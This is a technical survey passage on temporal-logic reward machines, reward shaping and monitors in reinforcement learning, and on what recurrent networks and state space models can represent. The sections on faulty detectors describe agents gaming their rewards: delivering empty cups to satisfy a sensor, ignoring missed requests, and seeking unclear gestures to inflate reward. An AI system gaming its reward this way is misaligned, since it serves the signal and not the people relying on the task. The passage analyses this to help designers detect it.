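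In 2019, Camacho and colleagues compared QRM with a Q-learner that saw the machine's state but updated its values only for that state. They used four tasks in an office grid (up to 20,000 steps per run), ten in a grid modelled on Minecraft (up to 600,000), and ten in a continuous world where the agent touches moving balls in a given order (up to 2 million). They ran each method 30 times in each environment. QRM learned much faster in all three. Part of its advantage came from sharing experience between tasks, because it updated the machines for every task after each step, while the ordinary learner kept the tasks separate.

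### Rare rewards

An untrained robot acts more or less at random. If a delivery takes ten correct actions in a row and the robot has four actions to choose from, a random sequence succeeds about once in a million attempts. QRM helps a little, because the robot can learn even from an unrequested delivery what a requested one would have earned. But the robot still has to complete a delivery by chance.

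Potential-based shaping adds small rewards along the way. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each pair of environment state and memory. A step from (s, m) to (s′, m′) then earns an extra

γΦ(s′, m′) − Φ(s, m).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. If Φₜ is the potential at step t, the discounted extras add up to

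(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Camacho and colleagues compute a potential, Φ, from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen. For each machine state, they find the highest total discounted reward, v, and set Φ = −v. In their example, the agent must bring coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent gets the coffee, 1 after it does, and 0 once it has finished or stepped on a decoration. The table compares three policies in the fastest possible case.

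| Policy | Original total | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Get coffee at the first step, reach the office at the second | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Wander for ever without any event | 0 | 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + … = 0.9 |
| Step on a decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |

Each total has risen by 0.9. Shaping gives the agent 0.9 for stepping on a decoration, but the agent then receives nothing more, so this isn't the mistake it seems to be. The opposite sign, Φ = v, is equally valid and would subtract 0.9 for the same step. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't determine which potential makes learning fastest.

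In the 2019 experiments, shaping sped up QRM in the two grid worlds but made no difference in the continuous environment, the only one that used neural networks. The idea came from planning, where Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) used shaping to help planners that look only a few steps ahead. Their paper, *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, reported significantly better performance on problems from a planning competition.

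A potential that depends only on the machine's state helps little with the coffee rule, because m stays at 1 for the whole trip to the coffee machine and back. The potential should also reflect the robot's progress within the trip. Let d be the number of steps the robot needs to complete the delivery, and let Φ = 0.9ᵈ while an order is open and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the potential then adds nothing to the reward for a step in the right direction. With four steps to go, it subtracts about 0.07 for waiting and about 0.12 for a step in the wrong direction.

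The cancellation is also incomplete when an episode stops at step T, because the term γᵀΦ_T is left over. A robot that ends the episode at the desk with the cup still in its hand would keep 81% of what it would have earned by delivering at the last step. If each cup also incurs a penalty of 0.5, holding the cup would be better than delivering it. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends.

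### One policy for many formulas

Cloete and colleagues train a single policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. A program translates each formula into an automaton and extracts a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. The policy receives this sequence as input instead of the state of a single automaton. They add support for events with numerical parameters, such as "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)". Earlier systems divided space into hundreds or thousands of separate events. *PlatoLTL* uses a small network for each type of event to encode its parameters as part of the policy's description of the goal.

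The potential in *PlatoLTL* needs only a rough measure of closeness, such as the distance between the gripper and a cube. The detector still decides whether the event has happened. When a subgoal has several parts, measuring closeness by the part furthest from being achieved can mislead the agent. If the arm has to hold a cube at a target position, that measure draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore let the designer mark events that persist once achieved, such as holding the cube, so that the potential rewards progress on those first.

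The experiments covered four environments, with ten training runs for each method. In the hardest, where a robot arm handles coloured cubes, shaping raised success rates on the test formulas from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. It also greatly sped up learning for a pair of drones. It had little or no effect for a walking robot or in a grid world, probably because agents there already found the subgoals by exploring. A separate test confirmed that a potential over automaton states alone wasn't enough.

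Olivieri and colleagues handle rare rewards without using a potential. Their first-order formulas describe goals through quantities such as a car's coordinates, so they can use hindsight experience replay. When an attempt fails, this method stores a copy with the goal changed to the place the agent actually reached, which makes the copy a success. They combine this with artificial experiences for every memory state, as in QRM.

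The experiments compared plain learning, artificial memory states alone, hindsight alone, and the two techniques combined on four parking tasks, with 20 runs each. Plain learning failed completely on the more complex tasks. The artificial memory states helped most when the automaton was complicated, and hindsight helped most when the goal was hard to find. On the hardest task, only the combination learned a successful policy.

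A more detailed record of progress could also guide exploration. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) presents an algorithm that labels every part of a future formula as true, false or still open at each step. For "eventually key A and eventually key B", an agent that has picked up only key A gets a different record from one that has picked up only key B. A training method could use such differences to look for several distinct solutions. The paper includes a worked example but leaves experiments for later. With Past LTL, every part of the formula has a definite value at each step, so a monitor can keep the same kind of record without the "open" label.

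### Graded truth values

A true-or-false monitor gives no reward when the agent almost satisfies a formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) instead gives each event a value between 0 and 1. In the Cartpole task, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). The value of a larger formula is computed from the values of the smaller formulas in it.

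| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| eventually φ | the highest value of φ so far |
| always φ | the lowest value of φ so far |

The monitor stores these values in registers, starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outward. The monitor's size grows only in proportion to the formula's length. At every step, it multiplies the value of the whole formula by the amount the designer set and gives the agent the result as a reward. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, regardless of the other formulas.

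Two details of the published construction need correcting. For "φ until ψ", the monitor combines the highest value of ψ so far with the lowest value of φ so far. The lowest value should cover only the steps before the present one, but the printed rule includes the present step. The formula `not a until a` therefore gets 0 instead of 1 when a first happens. The product process also gives the policy the monitor's state but not its registers. That state advances in the same way on every history, so the policy needs the registers as well.

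The same idea works for Past LTL. The coffee bit becomes a number with the update

new m = max(request, min(1 − deliver, old m)),

and the reward is min(deliver, old m). But a formula that is correct for true-or-false events can behave badly with graded ones. Suppose `deliver` rises gradually as the robot approaches the desk with a cup.

| Step | request | deliver | Old m | Reward | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
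| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The completed delivery earns less than the near-delivery before it because the approach has already partly closed the order. If only a completed delivery closed the order, but the reward still used the graded event, the robot could stop just short of the desk and collect 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 6 with γ = 0.9. Completing the delivery would end these rewards.

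Graded rewards can therefore change the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping cannot do. Cloete and colleagues similarly criticise graded logics for favouring average closeness to satisfying the formula over the probability of satisfying it. A designer who wants the guidance without this risk can use the graded value as the potential for shaping.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and the environments' original hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They used Q-learning for the six grid worlds and, for the six control tasks, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts a neural network's action probabilities and limits the size of each change. They scored every training episode with a measure of task completion that the agent never saw, so the average scores reflect how fast the agent learned as well as its final policy.

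| Environment | Hand-written | True-or-false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

Graded monitors did better than true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, with Frozen Lake the exception. The gain was large in Acrobot and Pendulum but below three percentage points in six of the others. Grid worlds benefited least. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles there, so the researchers often kept true-or-false events. The hand-written reward beat both kinds of monitor in nine environments. Some hand-written rewards use information that the monitors did not have, but the result still shows that a correct formula can produce a reward that trains an agent poorly.

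### Temporal rules as limits

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to pursue one goal while keeping violations of a rule below a limit, which rewards on single histories cannot always express. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let monitors issue costs when the agent breaks a temporal rule. PPO then maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. After each update, the program adjusts the multiplier by

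λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − limit)),

so the penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks when it stays below it. The limit applies to the average, so individual runs can still break the rule badly.

In a driving simulator, the collision rate was 0.143 with a strict limit, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO. A looser limit gave a collision rate of 0.170 and raised the share of the route completed from 1% to 24%. The evidence is weak. Each method had only three training runs, and the spread between runs was about 0.11 for both the strict version and plain PPO. The strict version also averaged 154.3 collisions, compared with 8.0 for plain PPO, so which method looks safer depends on the measure. A variant that penalised only collisions, without any temporal rules, completed 27% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193, so it is unclear how much the temporal rules contributed.

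The monitors themselves cost little. In a simpler navigation environment, training took 235 seconds with them and 226 without.

### Goals about an infinite future

A Past LTL reward can be computed at each step because it depends only on past and current events. Many other temporal-logic goals, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the unsafe area", apply to an endless run, and the designer wants to maximise the probability that the whole run satisfies them. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* why these goals are much harder to learn.

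They first prove that no discounted reward can replace "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Suppose an agent has two options. A shortcut reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. A waiting room lets the agent move to the goal with probability 0.01 at each later step. The waiting room is better because it leads to the goal with probability 1. But if the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 and the waiting room only about 0.08.

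A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but the reward would fail again with an even slower waiting room. The designer has to fix the reward before knowing the probabilities, and Alur and colleagues show that any choice will fail for some probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. Scoring the agent by its long-run average reward per step solves the problem for reaching a goal and for staying safe. But under this scoring, no single reward machine for "the event happens infinitely often" works in every environment.

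A second result is about how much experience an agent needs. A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" if, with high probability, the number of steps at which its policy is clearly worse than optimal stays below a limit known in advance. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the specification, and the desired accuracy and confidence. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this property for reaching a goal or staying safe.

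The difficulty comes from very rare events. For any number of steps N, there is an environment in which some action looks safe but leads to disaster with a probability far below 1 in N. The agent will probably not see the disaster in N steps, but if it repeats the action forever, disaster is certain.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because the distant future hardly counts. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight. An event too rare to appear in a reasonable amount of experience therefore has almost no effect on a policy's value, and efficient algorithms with guarantees exist. These guarantees also apply to Past LTL rewards, because their product process is an ordinary discounted process with finitely many states.

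The discount factor γ becomes part of the goal. Suppose the coffee robot has one order to serve. A short route takes two steps but spills the coffee 20% of the time, and a long route takes eight steps and never spills. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.65 for the short route and 0.43 for the long one. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.78 and 0.92. The better route changes at about γ = 0.96, even though the formula stays the same. A designer who chooses γ only to make training stable therefore also sets how much risk of spilling is acceptable for a shorter route.

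### When the detector is wrong

All these methods assume that the detector reports the right events. Suppose it misses the request at step 1 of the eight-step coffee history.

| Step | What happens | Detector reports | Correct m | Monitor's m | Correct reward | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver | deliver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
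| 4 | deliver | deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bit is wrong for two steps, and the robot loses the reward it earned at step 3. If unrequested deliveries carry a penalty of 0.5, the robot also receives that penalty for serving someone who asked. The delivery then clears the bit, and the bit is correct from then on. Any correctly reported request or delivery repairs the coffee bit, because each sets it to a fixed value.

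Other memories don't recover from a detection error. If the robot earns a reward for every second delivery, one missed delivery swaps "even" and "odd", so every later reward goes to the wrong delivery until another error swaps them back. The memory for `P deliver` is star-free, but a single false report of a delivery still sets it permanently. A designer with an unreliable detector should therefore prefer rules that let later events reset the memory.

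Training curves may not reveal the problem. The monitor computes both the reward and the visible memory from the same wrong reports, so the two always agree. If the detector misses a tenth of all requests, the robot can learn to earn every available reward while ignoring those requests.

False alarms are especially harmful when a safety rule cancels all later rewards, as in Adalat and Belardinelli's method. A detector that wrongly reports a violation on one step in a thousand will cancel the remaining rewards in 63% of thousand-step episodes.

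One remedy is to let the monitor work with event probabilities, like those in Parac and colleagues' method. For the coffee rule, suppose the detector gives probabilities p for a request and q for a delivery, independent of each other and of earlier steps. The probability b that an order is open then follows

new b = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) × old b.

If the detector assigns a 30% probability to a request at step 1 and its later outputs have no uncertainty, b is 0.3 when the robot delivers at step 3. The monitor can then give the expected reward of 0.3, while a monitor that rounds each probability to the nearest whole number would give no reward.

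The assumption that errors are independent can be badly wrong. If the robot looks at the same unclear gesture for ten steps and the detector reports a 30% chance of a request each time, b rises to 97%, although the robot has learned nothing new. An agent rewarded in proportion to b could get more reward by looking at unclear gestures.

Research on training with formulas has mostly not addressed this problem. Cloete and colleagues leave uncertain and learned detectors to future work. Olivieri and colleagues describe hand-programmed detectors as "prone to errors". The solver in their method avoids programming mistakes but still relies on the measured position and weight.

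### When the agent satisfies only the detector

An agent can also exploit a detector that works as designed. Suppose a sensor reports a delivery whenever a cup appears on the desk. The robot can skip the coffee machine and put down an empty cup after each request. The formula is correct and the monitor follows it exactly, but nobody gets coffee. Shaping can't help, because it preserves the optimal policy, which here is to deliver empty cups.

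Small mistakes in a definition can create such gaps. In Adalat and Belardinelli's description of Cartpole, the graded event for reaching the goal is the cart's position divided by the goal position, with no upper limit, so a cart that overshoots by 10% scores 1.1. The true-or-false version of "balanced" requires an angle of at most 0.209 but omits the absolute value, so a pole that leans far to the left would count as balanced. These mistakes may be only in the text, but the formulas would look just as reasonable if the code contained them too.

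Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how agents behave when a reward or rule captures only part of what the designer intended. In the navigation environment, the method with the highest reward, 23.23, had no memory for the temporal rules and had a violation cost of 56.98. In the driving simulator, one baseline's car barely moved, averaging a speed of 0.07 and completing only 8% of the route, which Zhang and colleagues call the "freezing robot problem". One variant of their method, with constraints that focused on collisions, covered an average distance of 0.07, compared with 12.79 for the version with the looser limit.

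These failures do not show up in the training reward, so the designer needs a measure that is not used in training, like the hidden task-completion score in Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments. For the coffee robot, the designer could ask a sample of people whether they got the coffee they asked for and compare their answers with the monitor's log.

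## Recurrent networks and state space models: what they can represent

Someone has to write the formula that a monitor uses. If the agent's own network could remember the relevant past events, the designer might not need a formula. For the coffee rule, a single artificial neuron with suitable weights is enough, though training might not find those weights.

### One neuron as a one-bit memory

A recurrent neuron has a state x, which is a single number, and updates it at each step:

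new x = tanh(w × old x + v).

The weight w is fixed after training. The input v comes from an ordinary feedforward network that receives the current events. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the state always lies between those values.

The coffee monitor's bit is a flip-flop, a one-bit memory with the commands set, reset and keep. In *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2023) give conditions under which a tanh neuron behaves the same way. They choose a range of low states, a range of high states, and a range of inputs for each command. A "set" input must take every state into the high range, a "reset" input must take every state into the low range, and a "keep" input must leave each state in its current range. Because these are ranges rather than single points, small errors in the input or state do not change the stored bit or build up.

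The weight w must be greater than 1. Let f(x) = tanh(wx), and let a < b be two numbers with a − f(a) > b − f(b). The ranges are then as follows.

| | General condition | With w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low states | −1 to f(a) | −1 to −0.71 |
| High states | f(b) to 1 | 0.71 to 1 |
| Reset inputs | w(a − 1) or less | −2.88 or less |
| Keep inputs | w(b − f(b)) to w(a − f(a)) | −0.53 to 0.53 |
| Set inputs | w(b + 1) or more | 2.88 or more |

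The last column uses a = −0.44 and b = 0.44, the points where f has slope 1, which give the widest range of keep inputs. The conditions for the high range hold even in the worst case. The lowest possible state is −1, so a set input makes w × old x + v at least −w + w(b + 1) = wb, and the new state is at least tanh(wb) = f(b). For a keep input, the lowest high state, f(b), and the lowest keep input also give a sum of wb, so the new state is at least f(b).

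For the coffee rule, let v be +3 if there is a request, −3 if there is a delivery without a request, and 0 otherwise. The neuron starts at −1.

| Step | Event | Input v | Old x | New x | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | +3 | −1.00 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver | −3 | 0.91 | −0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | deliver | −3 | −0.83 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | request | +3 | −1.00 | 0.76 | 0 |
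| 6 | nothing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 7 | nothing | 0 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 8 | deliver | −3 | 0.95 | −0.80 | 1 |

The reward depends on the old state and the current event, as in the monitor. One more unit can compute it as max(0, old x + d − 1), where d is 1 if there is a delivery and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0.91 at step 3, 0.95 at step 8 and 0 at every other step, and applying a threshold of one half gives the correct rewards.

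During a long run of empty steps, the state settles at about 0.96 and stays there. With a weight of 1 or less, it would drift towards 0. If w = 0.9, for example, a state of 1 falls below 0.2 within ten empty steps. A larger weight tolerates more noise but needs stronger commands. With w = 4, inputs up to 2.15 in size leave the bit unchanged, and setting it takes an input of at least 5.32.

The effect of inputs between the keep and set ranges depends on how often they occur. With w = 2, one input of +1 moves the state only from −1 to −0.76, but four in a row take it to 0.79. If the detector reports an unclear gesture as a third of a request for four steps in a row, the neuron will register an order.

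### Chains of flip-flops

Longer formulas need several bits. A cascade is a recurrent network whose neurons are in a fixed order. Each neuron receives the current events and the previous states of the neurons before it, but nothing from the neurons after it.

Take the reward for a request, a delivery and another delivery in that order, with any gaps:

`deliver and Y P(deliver and Y P request)`.

Two flip-flops are enough to track this reward. A request sets the first, and a delivery sets the second if the first was already set. The robot earns the reward for a delivery if the second flip-flop was already set, which happens at steps 4 and 8 of the eight-step history.

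The bits of any Past LTL monitor fit this arrangement. Each `φ S ψ` sets, resets or keeps one bit, and each `Y φ` sets or resets one at every step. The values of φ and ψ depend only on current events and the bits of smaller formulas, so those bits can come first in the chain. A formula whose monitor stores k bits therefore needs at most k neurons.

The Krohn-Rhodes theorem, from 1965, applies when the designer starts from an automaton instead of a formula. It shows that a chain of simple parts can simulate any finite automaton, using flip-flops and parts that permute their states, such as a counter modulo 3. Flip-flops alone are enough if the automaton never counts in cycles. The converse also holds, so chains of flip-flops can recognise exactly the star-free patterns.

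To track whether the number of deliveries is even or odd, a bit would have to flip at each delivery, so its command would depend on its own current value. But in a chain, a bit's command can depend only on the events and the earlier bits.

Knorozova and Ronca replace each flip-flop with a neuron and use a feedforward network to approximate the commands. They conclude that cascades of tanh neurons with positive weights can recognise every star-free language. The same is true of neurons that output only the sign of w × old x + v.

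### Why positive weights cannot count in cycles

Knorozova and Ronca prove that, with positive weights, the regular languages these cascades recognise are exactly the star-free ones. This holds even though a neuron's state is a real number, which could in principle store much more than one bit, such as a count encoded in its decimal places.

Suppose the robot delivers at every step, so the first neuron's input never changes. Since w is positive, a higher old state gives a higher new state. If the first update raises the state, the second update therefore raises it again. The state keeps moving in one direction, and because it cannot go beyond −1 or 1, it converges. The second neuron then receives a converging input, and its state converges too. The same argument applies to each later neuron in the cascade.

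A reward for every second delivery has to alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The network's output is a continuous function of its states, so when the states converge, the output converges too and cannot keep alternating. The same reasoning applies to a repeated block of several steps, because composing increasing functions gives another increasing function.

Nothing in this argument depends on rounding. It holds even if the neurons compute with exact real numbers.

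The theorem does not settle whether such cascades can recognise patterns beyond the regular languages, such as "more requests than deliveries so far". Knorozova and Ronca (2024) show that they cannot when such a pattern has a neutral event. An empty step is neutral for "more requests than deliveries", so no cascade of any size with positive weights can recognise it. The same holds for reaching a goal on an infinite grid. The question remains open for patterns without a neutral event.

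In the proof, the network receives the neutral event repeatedly. Its state converges to a resting point, and its output must stay the same throughout. The network must also give the same outputs for any later events, whether it starts from the resting point or from its original state. The proof therefore only needs to consider resting points, and a neuron has few of them. With w = 2 and v = 0, they are the solutions of x = tanh(2x): −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Other inputs shift the solutions and may remove some, but there are never more than three. The lowest is never above −0.71, the highest is never below 0.71, and the middle one lies between those two values.

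Each neuron can thus be labelled low, middle or high. If two network states have the same labels, their first neurons have the same resting point. Their second neurons then receive the same input in the limit, so they also have the same resting point, and so on down the cascade. A cascade of n neurons has at most 3ⁿ combinations of labels, and an automaton with at most 3ⁿ states can compute the same function.

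This gives a minimum size for the network. Tracking which of ten people have an open order takes 1,024 memory states. Six neurons in a positive-weight cascade can provide at most 3⁶ = 729 states, so the cascade needs at least seven, and ten flip-flops are enough. On a 12-by-9 grid with outer walls, tracking the agent's position from its moves takes 108 states and so at least five neurons. A neuron with a weight of 1 or less has only one resting point for each input, so it cannot retain information through a long run of neutral events.

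### Negative weights and cycles

Knorozova and Ronca show that a single neuron with a negative weight can recognise a regular pattern that is not star-free. With w = −2 and no input, the neuron's state alternates between 0.96 and −0.96 at each step, so the sign of its state indicates whether the number of steps so far is even.

Counting every second delivery is harder if the robot may idle between deliveries, because the bit must then reverse on a delivery and keep its value on an empty step. Reversing the bit requires the new state to fall as the old state rises, while keeping it requires the new state to rise with the old one. A single neuron can't do both because the weight on its previous state has only one sign. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that ordinary tanh and sign neurons cannot act as a true modulo-2 counter.

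A second-order neuron can, because it multiplies the input by the state instead of adding it:

new x = tanh(w × old x × v).

If w = 2 and the input is −1 for each delivery and +1 for every other step, a delivery reverses the sign of the state and any other step preserves it.

Cycles between neurons also make counting possible. For example, two flip-flops, A and B, can track whether the number of deliveries is odd. Both start low. Each delivery sets A if B is low, resets A if B is high, and copies A's old value into B. Each flip-flop's command therefore depends on the other's state but not on its own. Successive deliveries take the pair (A, B) from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), then back to (0, 0). Other steps change neither bit, so the number of deliveries is odd exactly when A and B differ.

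Knorozova and Ronca prove that networks with arbitrary connections between flip-flop neurons can recognise every regular language. Restricting the network to a cascade, which has no cycles, removes about half the connections, so in theory training needs fewer examples. The extra power of cycles is unnecessary for a reward in Past LTL.

### State space models

An ordinary recurrent network has to process a history one step at a time, because each state passes through tanh before the next update. State space models remove this bottleneck. Each layer has a list of numbers h as its state and updates it by

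new h = gate × old h + increment,

and a feedforward network then computes the layer's output from the new h and the current input. The gate and the increment may depend on the current input but not on h. Two successive updates can therefore be merged into one of the same form:

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can merge the steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, processing a thousand steps in about ten parallel rounds. State space models have become a serious alternative to transformers for language. In general, the gate is a matrix. In Mamba, one of the best-known examples, the matrix is diagonal, so each number in h has its own multiplier, which depends on the input. In the earlier S4 model, the gate is time-invariant, meaning it is the same at every step.

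The update for "since" almost has this form already. Alsmann and colleagues implement `φ S ψ` with the value of φ as the gate and the value of ψ as the increment. For the coffee memory, this gives

new h = (1 − deliver) × old h + request.

A delivery multiplies the old value of h by 0, and any other step multiplies it by 1. Two requests with no delivery between them raise h to 2, so the layer outputs the smaller of h and 1.

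The reward also needs the previous value of this bit, and a layer's output network has access only to the new state. A second layer can supply the previous value by a method from Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. Its state k follows the rule

new k = ¼ × old k + current bit.

The whole-number part of k is the current bit. The previous bit adds either 0 or ¼, and all the bits before it together add at most 1/12. So the previous bit was 1 if the fractional part is at least ¼, and 0 if it is at most 1/12.

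| Step | Event | Order open, h | k | Previous bit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | deliver | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | request | 1 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | nothing | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | nothing | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | deliver | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

A multiplier of ½ would be less safe because the binary numbers 0.0111… and 0.1 can be arbitrarily close, so a small rounding error could change the answer.

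Alsmann and colleagues translate every Past LTL formula in this way, with one layer for each level of nesting. Their general recipe gives `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)` four layers, although the two above are enough. Sarrof and colleagues start from automata instead. They build a flip-flop from a single layer and use the Krohn-Rhodes theorem to stack these layers, with an extra layer between each pair to pass on the previous state. Some patterns have a much smaller direct construction. For example, two layers can check matching brackets up to a fixed depth, with one tracking the depth and the other storing the last bracket at each depth.

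### Even length and non-negative gates

A diagonal model with non-negative gates and fixed precision, meaning a constant number of bits, cannot recognise the strings of even length over a single letter. Alsmann and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the one for tanh neurons. When the same letter repeats, the first layer's gate and increment are constant. Because the gate is non-negative, each number in the state moves in only one direction. It has only finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing. The second layer then receives a constant input, so its state eventually stops changing too, and the same applies to each later layer. Once all layers have stopped changing, the model gives the same answer for even and odd lengths.

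Alsmann and colleagues state this for one repeated letter, but it also holds for a repeated block. Reading the whole block still updates each number in the state by a rising function, so the state must eventually stop changing as the block repeats. With a fixed number of bits, the model also has finitely many states, so it can recognise only regular languages. These models therefore recognise exactly the star-free languages.

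Sarrof and colleagues reach a similar result under different assumptions. Their "finite precision" limits only the digits after the point and allows whole numbers of any size, so a state can grow without limit. Their proof relies on a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's numbers so that the output still converges. The regular languages these models can recognise are exactly the star-free ones, but they can also recognise some languages that are not regular.

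The assumptions about precision or output matter much more here than they did for tanh neurons. With exact arithmetic, a layer with gate 1 and increment 1 can count deliveries indefinitely, and an output function that computes remainders could then identify every second one. A feedforward network of the usual kind cannot compute these remainders for all counts, because it consists of a fixed number of straight pieces and so can switch between "even" and "odd" only a limited number of times.

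Sarrof and colleagues found that all the input-dependent models available in 2024 had non-negative gates, because designers computed the gates with exponential or sigmoid functions, which are never negative. The limit therefore applied to real systems, including Mamba, and came from a design choice that can be changed.

### What other gates add

The next table lists results for other gates alongside the one above. "Exact" means the model recognises the languages listed and no others. "Lower bound" means it recognises at least those languages.

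| Gate | Number of bits | Languages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, non-negative, input-dependent | fixed | Past LTL | exact |
| Time-invariant | fixed | formulas with Y, P and modular predicates | lower bound |
| Mixture of the two, in different layers | fixed | Past LTL with modular predicates | lower bound |
| Products of reflections, input-dependent | fixed | all regular languages | exact |
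| Any input-dependent matrix | fixed | all regular languages | exact |
| Diagonal, non-negative, input-dependent | grows with the logarithm of the length | Past LTL with counting | lower bound |

**Time-invariant gates.** A layer with a constant gate can count steps. To track whether the step number is even, it starts with the pair (1, 0) and swaps the entries at every step. With m entries and a gate that moves each entry one place along, it tracks the step number modulo m. Alsmann and colleagues combine this counting with the operators Y and P, which also work with constant gates.

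Sarrof and colleagues prove that time-invariant models cannot recognise whether the number of deliveries is even when other steps may come between them. The proof covers gates that rotate numbers in the complex plane, provided every angle is a rational number of degrees. All the rotations in such a model come full circle together after some number of steps, W. If the robot delivers once every W steps, the rotations cancel and no longer help to separate odd counts from even ones.

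Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that time-invariant models with fixed precision cannot hold the coffee bit either. In these models, a request and a delivery can differ only in what they add to the state. If the two events alternate many times with long idle periods between them, the model should eventually fail to track which came last.

The conjecture fails for the arithmetic the paper assumes, in which a sum that is too large stays at the largest number M, and one that is too small stays at −M. Let a layer store two numbers, h and u. At each step, the constant gate replaces h with h + u and u with 0. A request then adds M to both, and a delivery subtracts M from both. A request therefore adds M to h twice, immediately and at the next step. If no other event occurs, this brings h to M from any starting value, and further empty steps leave it there. A delivery brings h to −M in the same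 way. The output network can use the current event if there is one and the sign of h if there isn't. This construction relies on sums reaching the limit, so the conjecture may still hold for arithmetic in which they never do.

A mixture of diagonal and time-invariant layers can handle both S and modular predicates. Alsmann and colleagues think it unlikely that such mixtures can count events in cycles, but have not proved it.

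**Negative and complex values.** If an input-dependent gate may be negative, one number is enough to track every second delivery. The state starts at 1, a delivery multiplies it by −1, and any other step multiplies it by 1. (The main text of Sarrof and colleagues' paper multiplies by 0 on other steps, which would erase the state. A proof in the appendix has the correct value.)

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extend the analysis to gates that are not diagonal. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. They prove that with finite precision, a model can recognise whether the number of events is even only if some layer has a gate with an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. Having such a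 gate doesn't guarantee that the model can do this.

Even with negative eigenvalues, a layer whose eigenvalues are all real ends up alternating between at most two values when it receives the same input repeatedly. Several layers can still count in fours or eights, because each can reverse half as often as the one below. Counting in threes requires an eigenvalue that isn't real, either in a single gate or in a product of successive gates. For example, a complex eigenvalue can rotate the state by 120 degrees at each delivery.

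Real matrices can do the same by swapping entries. A matrix that swaps two entries of a list is a reflection, and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In a list of three entries, swapping the first two and then the last two moves every entry round a cycle, so repeating this pair of swaps counts modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues apply this idea to DeltaNet, a model whose gate has the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Raising the upper limit of β to 2 lets the gate's one variable eigenvalue, 1 − β, reach −1 instead of stopping at 0, so a single gate can be a reflection.

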